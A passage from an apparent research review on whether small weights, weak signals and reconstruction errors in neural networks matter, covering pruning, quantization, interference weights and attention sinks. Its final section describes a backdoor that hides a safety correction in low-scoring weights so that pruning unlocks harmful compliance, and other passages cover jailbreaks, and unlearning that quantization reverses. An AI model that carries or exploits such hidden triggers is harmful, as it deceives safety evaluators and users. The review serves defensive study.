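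Finally, Yin and colleagues compared pruning with quantization, which stores every weight at lower precision instead of deleting some. For pruning, the rank correlation between the amount of compression and the loss of performance was between 0.975 and 1 at every difficulty level they tabulated. For quantization, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.87. They concluded that pruning separates easy tasks from hard ones in a way that quantization does not.

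### Stored computation or less room for error?

In the study, deleting small weights reduced performance more on hard tasks than on easy ones. But the same result would appear if the small weights held nothing specific to hard tasks and deleting them only slightly disrupted the whole model.

For example, suppose pruning shifts the margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the runner-up, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The model then gets a question with a margin of 3 wrong about once in 740 cases, and a question with a margin of 0.5 wrong in 31% of cases. Errors also accumulate over long solutions. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 10-step solution succeeds 90% of the time and a 200-step solution 13% of the time.

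Guessing also affects some of the comparisons. A model that scores 70% on two-option questions loses 29% of its score if it falls to chance, while a model that scores 50% on four-option questions loses half. The harder version can therefore show a larger relative loss even if pruning destroys the model's ability completely in both cases. Guessing does not explain everything in the study, because OpenBookQA scores fell more than PIQA scores, even though falling to chance would be a smaller relative loss on OpenBookQA.

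The same problem affects newer work. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. They report that the model kept 84% of its performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning. On MMLU, one of the knowledge tests, its score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, and guessing alone earns 25%. The model therefore kept 43% of its score above the guessing level. It kept 25% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where guessing earns almost nothing. A difference remains, but it is much smaller than the reported one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives nearly equal figures, about 90% on MMLU and 87% on GSM8K.

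A better test would disturb each layer's output by the same amount in another way, for instance by deleting fewer weights at random, and check whether performance still drops more on hard tasks. Yin and colleagues report no random deletion of comparable size. Some later work has such controls. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), for example, compares the weights it prunes with a random set of matching magnitudes.

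Quantization can serve as a rough control, since it disturbs weights of all sizes. (It is only rough because 4-bit rounding also turns the smallest weights into zeros.) If the small weights specifically stored what hard tasks need, quantization should not show the same pattern, which is what Yin and colleagues reported. Later studies disagree with them:

- *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports losses of 4.17 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, 1.40 on the easier MATH-500 and none on GSM8K, for a 32-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations.
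- *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also finds that the losses grow with the difficulty of the problems.
- Zhang, Kwek and colleagues rounded a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to 3 bits. Its AIME score fell from 65.6% to 46.7%, while its score on an easy test about sequences of events barely moved (99.9% to 99.3%). Removing half of the weights produced the same pattern, with scores of 23.3% and 97.6%.

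Even in the original study, the correlations for quantization rise with difficulty, from 0.67 with two answer options to 0.87 with four. All this favours the explanation that hard tasks leave less room for error. Yin and colleagues also found the original pattern when they pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT, which delete some fairly large weights and keep some small ones, so the pattern does not depend on weight magnitude alone.

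In reasoning models, some of the apparent loss of ability after pruning is a failure to stop. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested pruned models on problems that the unpruned versions had solved. When they raised the sparsity of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 60%, the share of wrong final answers hardly changed (4.5% to 5.4%), but the share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. About 40% of the unfinished attempts at 60% sparsity contained the right answer, which typically appeared an eighth of the way through, but the models kept going, often in loops. Letting them write four times as much barely helped at this sparsity.

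Nguyen and colleagues also fed the pruned model the unpruned model's reasoning. At 60% sparsity, it still gave a probability above 0.9 to stopping where the unpruned model had stopped. They then added to the residual stream a direction that distinguishes attempts that finish from attempts that loop. This made the pruned models stop more often and raised their accuracy without restoring any weights. Much of the ability was therefore still present. At 70% sparsity, the probability of stopping at the right place fell to about 0.04.

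Other compressed models also write more. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a pruned model whose reasoning on GSM8K grew from 386 to 799 tokens. Its score fell by only 1.9 points on GSM8K, but by 14 points on AIME. Quantization can have a similar effect. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a small model quantized to 3 bits produced reasoning 32% longer than the original model's on one benchmark.

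The failure of regrowth to restore performance is better evidence that the small weights stored knowledge, because further training should easily correct a mere disturbance. But the damage is not always "irreversible". Sun and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda, then trained the remaining weights for three days on general web text. This lowered perplexity from 7.26 to 5.98, close to the original 5.68. RoBERTa was retrained only on data for its particular task, which may not contain what pruning had removed. The two experiments also used different models and pruning scores, so neither refutes the other.

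Factual recall gives some further support to the idea of storage, since a short answer leaves little room for errors to accumulate. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues asked their 70-billion-parameter model questions that require combining several facts from memory. It answered 13.3% exactly right before pruning and 6.7% after losing half of its weights, but only 4.7% after 3-bit quantization, which removes far fewer weights. The facts seem to depend on many weights having roughly the right values, and this result doesn't show that the small weights in particular store them.

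On either explanation, the deleted weights were not negligible for the hard inputs.

### Which inputs and behaviours suffer

Even within a single task, average accuracy can hide damage to some classes. Hooker and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of each ImageNet class changed differently from overall accuracy. The difference was statistically significant for 68 of the 1,000 classes at 30% sparsity, 170 at 50%, and 637 at 90%. About 50 classes would pass their threshold by chance, so the result at 30% is weak evidence, but the counts at 50% and 90% are far beyond chance.

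Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which the most common prediction of the 30 pruned models differed from that of the 30 unpruned ones. At 90% sparsity, the predictions differed on 10% of the test images. The unpruned models classified only about 40% of such images correctly. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine a sample of affected and unaffected images. The affected images more often had a wrong or inadequate label (20%, against 9% of unaffected images), showed several objects (59% against 40%) or required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab (44% against 9%). Hooker and colleagues say the damage falls on rare cases, but many of these images are ambiguous. Ambiguous images have small margins, so again a general disturbance could explain much of the result.

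Hooker and colleagues found that quantization affects classes less unevenly than pruning does, but they mainly compared 8-bit quantization with 90% sparsity, which reduces accuracy far more. At the same average accuracy of 76.46%, one form of 8-bit quantization significantly affected 119 classes, compared with 68 for pruning at 30% sparsity.

Borobia and colleagues report a seemingly contrary result. They trained sparse autoencoders on models before and after pruning, and counted a feature as surviving if it had a close match in both. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. However, two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. If the autoencoders for the original and pruned models began from the same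 starting point, as seems to be the case, rare features might match because training had hardly changed them. Survival also did not predict importance, since removing surviving features changed the model's output no more than removing the others.

Memorised text is a clearer case of a rare behaviour that depends on apparently redundant parts. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports that language models reproduce less of their training text word for word as sparsity increases. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing attention heads that looked redundant on a general language benchmark greatly reduced such copying, while benchmark performance held steady or improved. Removing random heads also reduced copying, but it raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL from 10 to 147. The experiment removed whole heads rather than small weights, but it shows how a part can be negligible on average and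 still produce specific outputs.

Pruning can strengthen or weaken a model's safety behaviour. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that moderate pruning with Wanda made chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning aimed at unsafe outputs raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing whole layers from small models lowered refusal rates for unsafe requests from 66–97% to 29–51%. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that good performance after compression does not show whether safety, fairness or privacy has survived. None of these models had been prepared by an attacker, which is a separate danger.

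### Small changes that rounding can undo

Quantization also shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on small changes to its weights. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget something, such as a copyrighted book, while keeping its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that include a safeguard for those other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantization to 8 bits brought back almost nothing.

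Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. With N bits, the spacing is the largest magnitude in the group of weights divided by 2ᴺ⁻¹. If the largest weight is 0.8, the spacing is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.33, the change survives at 8 bits, where the values round to about 0.319 and 0.331, but disappears at 4 bits, where both round to 0.3. When the spacing is 0.1, a change of 0.01 crosses a rounding boundary only about one time in ten, so the quantized model ends up close to a quantized copy of the model before unlearning.

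This result matters for a different kind of sparse account, which compares a model before and after training and discards the small differences. In these models, it would discard the changes that cause the forgetting. The result is not evidence that small weights store knowledge, because a weight of any size can change by a small amount.

Follow-up studies confirm the effect and show that developers can reduce it. *DurableUn* (2026) finds that simulated 4-bit rounding brings back forgotten content while accuracy on everything else stays about the same. It also finds that 8-bit rounding does not bring the content back. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery of more than 80% in some settings, and reduces it by training for a larger difference between the outputs before and after unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the unlearning update in a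 few directions, so the changes are large enough to survive rounding.

With two other methods, forgetting largely survived 4-bit rounding. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery across its measures. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a measure of remembered knowledge from news articles rose by 9 points to 29, but the one for books fell. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed larger updates to the most relevant parts of the model. This prevented most of the recovery but sometimes seriously harmed the model's other abilities. In one case, its score on trivia questions fell from 6.7 to zero.

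Deleting the relevant weights does not reliably remove knowledge from a model either. *Roots Beneath the Cut* describes an attack on image generators whose developers had pruned unwanted concepts. The positions of the zeros revealed enough about the deleted weights for the attack to restore the concepts without any data or further training.

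## Measurements of single weights and weak signals inside transformers

Pruning removes millions of weights at once, so it can't show which small weights a model needs or what they do. Researchers have to measure the effect of one connection at a time to find that out, which so far has been practical only in very small models. In larger models, most of the evidence concerns signals rather than single weights. Some signals have almost no direct effect on the output but a considerable indirect one.

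### Interference weights in a toy model

Interference weights, the connections that exist only because feature directions overlap, are easiest to recognise in a network whose task is known exactly. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used one of the networks that Elhage and colleagues had built to study superposition. It receives 100 features, each active 2% of the time, compresses them into 20 numbers and tries to recover the original 100:

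h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Substituting the first line into the second gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW holds the net connections from every input feature to every output, which researchers call virtual weights. The task of copying each feature to its own output needs only the 100 virtual weights on the diagonal. The other 9,900 result from the overlap.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions is a smaller case. Of its 25 virtual weights, five equal 1, ten equal 0.31 and ten equal −0.81. A magnitude threshold of 0.5 keeps the ten negative weights as well as the five on the diagonal, although copying requires only the diagonal ones.

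Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between an observed weight and the ideal weight, which the network would have if its features did not have to share dimensions. Under this definition, every weight can be partly real and partly interference. The second classifies each weight as entirely real or entirely interference, based on its effect on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A virtual weight is real if setting it alone to zero raises the loss by more than a small amount (0.0001 in their test).

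In the copying network, this test picks out a group of clearly positive weights. Olah and colleagues also trained the network a second time from a different random start. The real weights were positive again, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two runs.

Size separates real weights from interference weights fairly well in that network, but not in a harder one that they built to resemble language models more closely. The harder network has to compute ReLU(Ax + v) for 128 features represented in 16 dimensions, where only about 200 of A's 16,384 possible connections are nonzero. Its real weights and interference weights overlapped in size. "If we could just ignore small weights, things would be much easier," they write. They describe the work as very preliminary, and they could not find a version of this network that kept all the properties they wanted once training had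 fully converged.

### A transformer written out as 331 million connections

Turner, Wu and Batson applied the same idea to a language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their transformer, trained on English text and code, has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features because single MLP units tend to respond to several unrelated things. They then multiplied the matrices between every pair of endpoints, which gave six families of virtual weights. A "token" in the table can also be one of 1,024 positions in the text, so there are 5,120 possible inputs.

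| Family | What each weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | The current token to the score of a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | A transcoder feature to the score of a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens to logits through attention | A token that one of four heads attends to, and a score | 83.9 million |
| Tokens to features | The current token to a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
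| Tokens to features through attention | A token that a head attends to, and a feature | 83.9 million |
| Query–key | A pair of tokens, setting how strongly a head attends from one to the other | 104.9 million |

With a correction for the transcoder's error, these 331 million weights reproduce the original model's output exactly. But training could not set them independently. For example, the 16.8 million direct connections from one vocabulary token to another all come from about 2.1 million trained numbers. Adjusting one useful connection changes many others, and some of those become large only as a side effect.

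### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Varₚ(a)] = ½ · E[aᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)a]

For a given place in the text, p lists the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and a lists how much the weight adds to each of their scores. Varₚ(a) is the variance of those additions, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. E is the average over the text. Variance is a sensible measure here because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Half the variance approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, a measure of difference that is zero when the two are identical. Its unit is the nat. (The approach descends from Optimal Brain Damage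 and similar pruning scores.)

If a weight w leads directly to the score of a single token j, the formula reduces to ½w² · E[s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)], where s is the activation that the weight multiplies and pⱼ is the token's probability. The effect depends on the token's probability as well as the weight. If s is 1, a weight of 2 leading to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effect of 0.00002 nats. A weight of 0.5 leading to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effect of 0.02 nats, a thousand times as much.

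Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. The loss at each place in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A positive score means that the weight improves predictions, and a negative one means that it makes them worse. For a weight that leads directly to one token's score, helpfulness is the average of

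log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw · [1 if j comes next, otherwise 0].

For a positive weight, the first term is never above zero, because removing the weight frees some probability for the other tokens. The second term can outweigh it, but only where token j comes next. A positive weight towards a token that never comes next is therefore harmful whenever it has any effect.

Effectiveness takes less compute to estimate than helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights from 537 million tokens of text. A single weight usually helps in some places and hurts in others, so finding the sign of its average effect takes a lot of text. Computing helpfulness takes little compute for the three families that lead directly to logits but a lot for the other three, so for the model as a whole they measured it on random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

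### A harmful large weight and a useful weak one

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter that appears in capitals in some of the paper titles it was trained on. After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". The direct path from the current token ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first, but "E" ranks first overall because it scores fairly well on all three.

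The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to the token "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so by the argument above this weight can only make predictions worse. It has very little effect, because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", which lead to plausible continuations in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second.

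The line-break feature mentioned earlier illustrates the opposite error, because a weak weight matters there. The feature responds to line breaks inside repeated blocks of code declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs almost exactly cancel (the slope of one against the other is −0.993). Their sum never exceeds about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature. The largest weights alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks location, while the weight from the newline token itself ranks far down among the weak positive ones.

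Attention to earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");", activates the feature. This input is about equally strong whether the current token is a newline or other whitespace. But the other whitespace tokens have strongly negative direct weights, so the feature needs far more input from attention to activate on them than on a newline. Sorting the weights by effectiveness puts the negative whitespace weights and the newline weight at the top, which makes the mechanism readable. A sparse account that kept only the largest positive weights would have dropped the newline connection and given a misleading explanation based on position.

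The largest virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they lead to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Sorting weights by effectiveness does not always separate the helpful ones from the harmful ones. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, sorting moves down the large harmful weights to Arabic script but leaves other harmful weights among the helpful ones.

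### How many of the connections matter

Across the whole model, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude, but effectiveness separated the two better than magnitude did. Among 1,111 sampled weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weights were roughly ten or more times as effective as any harmful one.

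They then deleted virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. Deleting 45% raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, 70% by 0.011 and 85% by 0.07. These increases are small for a model whose loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random from the vocabulary. Deleting weights by magnitude instead raised the loss much more at every level. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, severely damaged the model.

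The useful part of the model is still very large, even if choosing weights by effectiveness might seem to justify discarding most of them. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. The most helpful 2.43% of weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the top 13.6% accounted for 99%. In the full model, those shares come to about 8 million and 45 million weights, both more than the 2.9 million parameters of the original. The total effect of the harmful weights was about 8% as large as that of the helpful ones.

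The remaining tenth of the helpful total is small per weight but not in sum. If the sample is representative, the helpful effects of all 331 million weights add up to about 6.1 nats, so the last tenth is worth roughly 0.6 nats. A loss increase of that size would raise perplexity by about 80%. This is only a rough guide, because the effects of removing weights singly do not simply add up. (The helpful total already exceeds the 4.9 nats by which the model beats guessing.)

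Averages over text also hide rare effects. The cut that removed 70% of the weights discarded every weight with an effectiveness below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. A weight that shifts the prediction by 0.1 nats on one token in a billion has an effectiveness of 10⁻¹⁰, so it falls below the cut. A weight that has no effect on the training text has an effectiveness of zero, even if it might affect predictions on other text.

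The study's other limits restrict what it implies for large models:

- The transformer has one layer and no normalisation, and its loss was still falling when training stopped.
- Turner and colleagues left the transcoder's error out of the scoring, and some of its features still respond to unrelated things.
- A virtual weight is a product of matrices rather than a free parameter, so deleting one does not correspond to any edit of the original weights. A small virtual weight need not come from small trained weights.
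- The same model might look much sparser if someone described it in different units. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units, rather than a better score, are the way to a sparse description, and methods that decompose the parameters themselves look for such units.

There is only a partial check for models of ordinary size. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. These weights had no effect on that text, which fits the idea that they are interference.

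Even true interference is negligible only on ordinary inputs, since an attacker can choose an input on which the effects of many interference weights add up. Shi and colleagues review evidence for this from small synthetic networks. As superposition formed in Elhage and colleagues' networks, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen input changes. In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, a network with as many dimensions as classes had no overlapping directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. How much this mechanism contributes to attacks on large models is unknown. Olah and colleagues think it likely that alignment researchers can mostly ignore interference weights, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

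### Signals in directions that the output barely registers

A common shortcut in larger models is to multiply what a component adds to the residual stream directly by the unembedding matrix, which converts the stream into logits. A component with a small result appears to contribute little. This shortcut can miss large additions to the stream, because the unembedding matrix stretches some directions much less than others. Even a long vector in one of the weakest directions barely changes any logit.

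In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) ranked the directions of the residual stream in the Llama 2 models by how much the unembedding matrix stretches them, and called the 5% it stretches least "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, 256 of the 5,120 directions are dark, and one early MLP layer writes mostly into them. When he filtered that layer's output, the model's predictions stayed poor until the filter let the dark directions through.

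The dark signals turned out to support attention sinks. A head's attention always sums to 1, so when no earlier token is relevant, the head attends to the start-of-text token instead. The early MLP layer makes that token suitable for this role by adding a very long vector to it, almost entirely in the dark directions. The last few layers then remove the vector.

Cancedda confirmed this by exchanging the filtered signals between different prompts. The exchange scrambled every token except the start token, whose signal is the same in all prompts, and the dark directions then had no special importance. Filtering only the start token brought back the damage. When he kept the dark directions but removed another 25% of the stream after layer 12, the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74 nats. In a sample of generated text, the model wrote sensibly about grizzly bears with 90% of the directions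 left after layer 3, including the dark ones. It fell into meaningless repetition when the filter removed dark signals, but also when it removed a random 10%.

Only this signal's direct effect on the output is small. The start token also carries no information about the particular prompt, so attention sinks do not contain hidden reasoning. But they show that a weak direct effect is poor evidence that a component can be removed.

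Entropy neurons, which are in the last MLP layer, act through normalisation instead, as Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Their outgoing weights are unusually large but point almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Adding a vector in these directions makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation layer divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

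For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give the first a probability of 87%. If an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector equal in length to the residual stream, the total length grows by a factor of √2. The logits shrink to about 2.8, 1.4 and 0, which lowers the first token's probability to 77% without changing the ranking.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the normalisation factor frozen. Freezing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large difference for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. When a passage is repeated in GPT-2 Small's input, the model predicts each next token with high confidence. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its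 earlier average reduced the uncertainty of these predictions, measured as entropy, by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families of up to 7 billion parameters. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, so they do not explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

A magnitude threshold would keep entropy neurons because their weights are large, but methods that hold normalisation fixed, as attribution graphs do, would miss most of these neurons' effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that holding normalisation fixed also distorts estimates of each attention head's direct effect in GPT-2 Small, with an average error of 49% of the true effect.

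Baroni and colleagues also removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 models and trained the models a little further to adapt them. The loss of the largest model rose by only about 0.03 nats. In GPT-2 Medium, however, removing entropy neurons no longer had any effect, and the model had become overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. The one-layer transformer of Turner and colleagues also has no normalisation, so their scores could not have detected effects that work through it.

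Weak directions can also matter in the middle of a network. A weight matrix stretches different input directions by different factors, called its singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared these factors in Bert, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with those expected from random matrices. In some matrices, the smallest factors were smaller than expected and their directions lined up with patterns in the layer's actual inputs, which suggests that training had shaped them. Removing them raised the perplexity of the models tested, Bert and Pythia, and did more damage if the model had been fine-tuned first. The effect depends on the type of matrix, and the matrices that produce the output of attention showed almost no sign of it.

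### What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error of a feature dictionary can be a large part of the computation. Shi and colleagues calculate that 39% of the influence along paths from input to output passed through error nodes in the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied. It therefore matters for any account built on such dictionaries whether the error is noise or contains something the model uses.

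Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is far from random. Using autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they tried to predict this error from the original activation with a linear formula. The formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size and, depending on the autoencoder, 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

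The predictable part shrinks as autoencoders grow, so it probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers, the rest stayed about the same size as autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features did not change. New autoencoders reconstructed the rest less well than the predictable part, and the features they learned from it were harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total error in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues report it as 0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317), which is the unexplained share of the variance for a dictionary of m features. That share is about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. If the curve holds for larger dictionaries, none of the same kind would get below 18.6%.

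Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Gurnee had earlier found that reconstruction errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later work found that this gap disappears if the random changes point along the difference between two real activations. On average, the error seems to matter about as much as you would expect from its size.

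Rare features are especially likely to end up in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them recovered only three. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders recovered mainly the common ones. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders only on clinical text. Their errors were smaller and had a smaller linearly predictable part, which suggests that general autoencoders leave out specialised features because they lack room for them. Errors are also often larger on inputs unlike the training data, according to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026). An investigation of unusual behaviour may therefore depend on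 information that the autoencoder fails to capture.

The size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to which behaviour is missing. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders at the same place in Gemma 3 1B on three language tasks. On prompts with larger reconstruction errors, predictions from the features about how combined interventions would change the output were no worse. For one kind of mistake, predicting the wrong direction of change, the correlations with reconstruction error were between −0.11 and −0.01.

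In one case, a small share of the variance in a model's activations has most of the effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Claude models, finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. It then isolates the part of an activation that a few of these directions can express. Shi and colleagues report that, for selected concepts, this part typically contained 6% to 7% of the variance. In a task where the model had to name something from a category, replacing this part with the corresponding part of a second concept put the second concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest of the activation did so in only 5%. When the small part was suppressed, the models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

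The method looks for directions that affect the output, so some difference between the two parts is expected. Shi and colleagues note that no one seems to have replicated the result, and that it does not show whether autoencoders miss this part. But a dictionary that reproduced 93% of the variance could in principle miss it entirely. They also cite the reverse case, in which the direction with the most variance had almost no effect on the output after the first token, yet an autoencoder used 593 features to represent it.

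## Behaviour planted so that small weights decide it

Nearly all the models discussed so far came from ordinary training, so they show only what small weights happen to do. Experiments in which someone deliberately tampers with a model's weights can show what small weights are capable of.

Tampering can make a model look worse than it is under sparse interpretation, by putting a safeguard in the weights that are discarded, or make it look clean, by putting harmful behaviour there. Researchers have directly demonstrated hidden safeguards in both language models and image classifiers. The evidence for hidden harmful behaviour is older, and most of it concerns units that are inactive on ordinary inputs, not small weights.

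### A safeguard in the lowest-scoring weights

The tampered Qwen model described earlier comes from *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, which Egashira, Staab and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. They prepared five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each one, they put the harmful behaviour in weights with high pruning scores and a correction that cancelled it in the 1% to 5% of weights with the lowest scores. The full model contained both, so it looked safe. Pruning deleted the correction and left the harmful behaviour in place.

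Egashira and colleagues tested three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, and working the name "McDonald's" into answers. The Qwen figures given earlier are for the last of these. They pruned with magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT, the three methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Some tests used the 2:4 pattern, which deletes two of every four neighbouring weights so that certain graphics processors can run the model faster.

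The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that three of the tampered models each gave to 300 harmful requests, as judged by another language model. The figures in brackets are for the original models after the same pruning.

| Pruning | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 (7.7) | 2.0 (7.3) | 3.0 (3.0) |
| Magnitude, 20% | 95.7 (8.0) | 92.3 (9.0) | 94.3 (2.7) |
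| Wanda, 20% | 93.0 (9.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 91.7 (2.3) |
| Wanda, 50% | 93.0 (22.0) | 92.3 (16.3) | 80.7 (3.7) |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 86.7 (17.3) | 36.0 (14.3) | 89.3 (5.0) |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 50.7 (25.0) | 19.3 (18.7) | 70.7 (17.0) |

Pruning can weaken refusals even when nobody has tampered with the weights, which is why the comparison with the original models matters. Removing half of the original Llama's weights with Wanda raised harmful compliance from 7.3% to 16.3%. The same pruning raised it from 2.0% to 92.3% in the tampered version.

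After Wanda prunes the tampered Llama to 20% sparsity, the model complies with 93.3% of the harmful requests. Its average on five benchmarks is 65.5, almost the same as the 66.4 before pruning, so general damage to the model does not explain the compliance. The result at 50% sparsity, taken alone, might be explained by such damage, because the benchmark average drops to 38.6.

The other two behaviours followed the same pattern. The tampered Llama refused 0.5% of harmless questions before pruning and 97.3% after Wanda removed half its weights. The company name appeared in 0.1% of answers before pruning and 98.8% after.

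Safety tests on the full models would have raised no suspicion, and could even have made a tampered copy look safer than the original. The original Mistral 7B complied with 43.7% of the harmful requests, while the tampered version complied with only 6.7%. After Wanda removed half of the tampered version's weights, it complied with 91.7%.

The weakest result came from the 2:4 pattern with SparseGPT, where the tampered Llama complied with 19.3% of requests and the original with 18.7%, a difference of two requests out of 300. The tampered model's benchmark average had also fallen to 24.9, so it had little general ability left.

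SparseGPT also had a weaker effect on Llama at 20% sparsity, where compliance reached only 22.0%. General damage doesn't explain this, because the benchmark average stayed at 66.0. Survival of the correction doesn't explain it either, because SparseGPT deleted 99.7% of the weights that held it. More likely, SparseGPT rebuilt part of the correction's effect when it adjusted the remaining weights to preserve each layer's output.

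Egashira and colleagues used Wanda scores to choose which weights would hold the correction, but those weights were also small in magnitude. Magnitude pruning at 20% removed 99.8% of them in Llama and at least 95% in every model. A sparse interpretation that discarded the smallest 20% of weights would therefore have lost nearly all of this safeguard.

These weights may not have needed to store much. Egashira and colleagues suggest that refusals were easy to restore because the original models had already learned to refuse.

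### Putting the deleted weights back

To test whether losing the correction caused the harmful compliance, Egashira and colleagues pruned 50% of the weights, restored 5% and measured compliance again. In one version they restored exactly the weights that had held the correction. In the other they restored the 5% with the lowest scores in the tampered model, which is the best guess available to a user who has never seen the original.

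| Model and pruning method | 50% deleted | Correction restored | Lowest-scoring 5% restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda | 92.3 | 1.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| OLMo, Wanda | 80.7 | 5.0 | 71.0 |
| OLMo, SparseGPT | 89.3 | 2.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen, Wanda | 93.0 | 14.0 | 75.3 |
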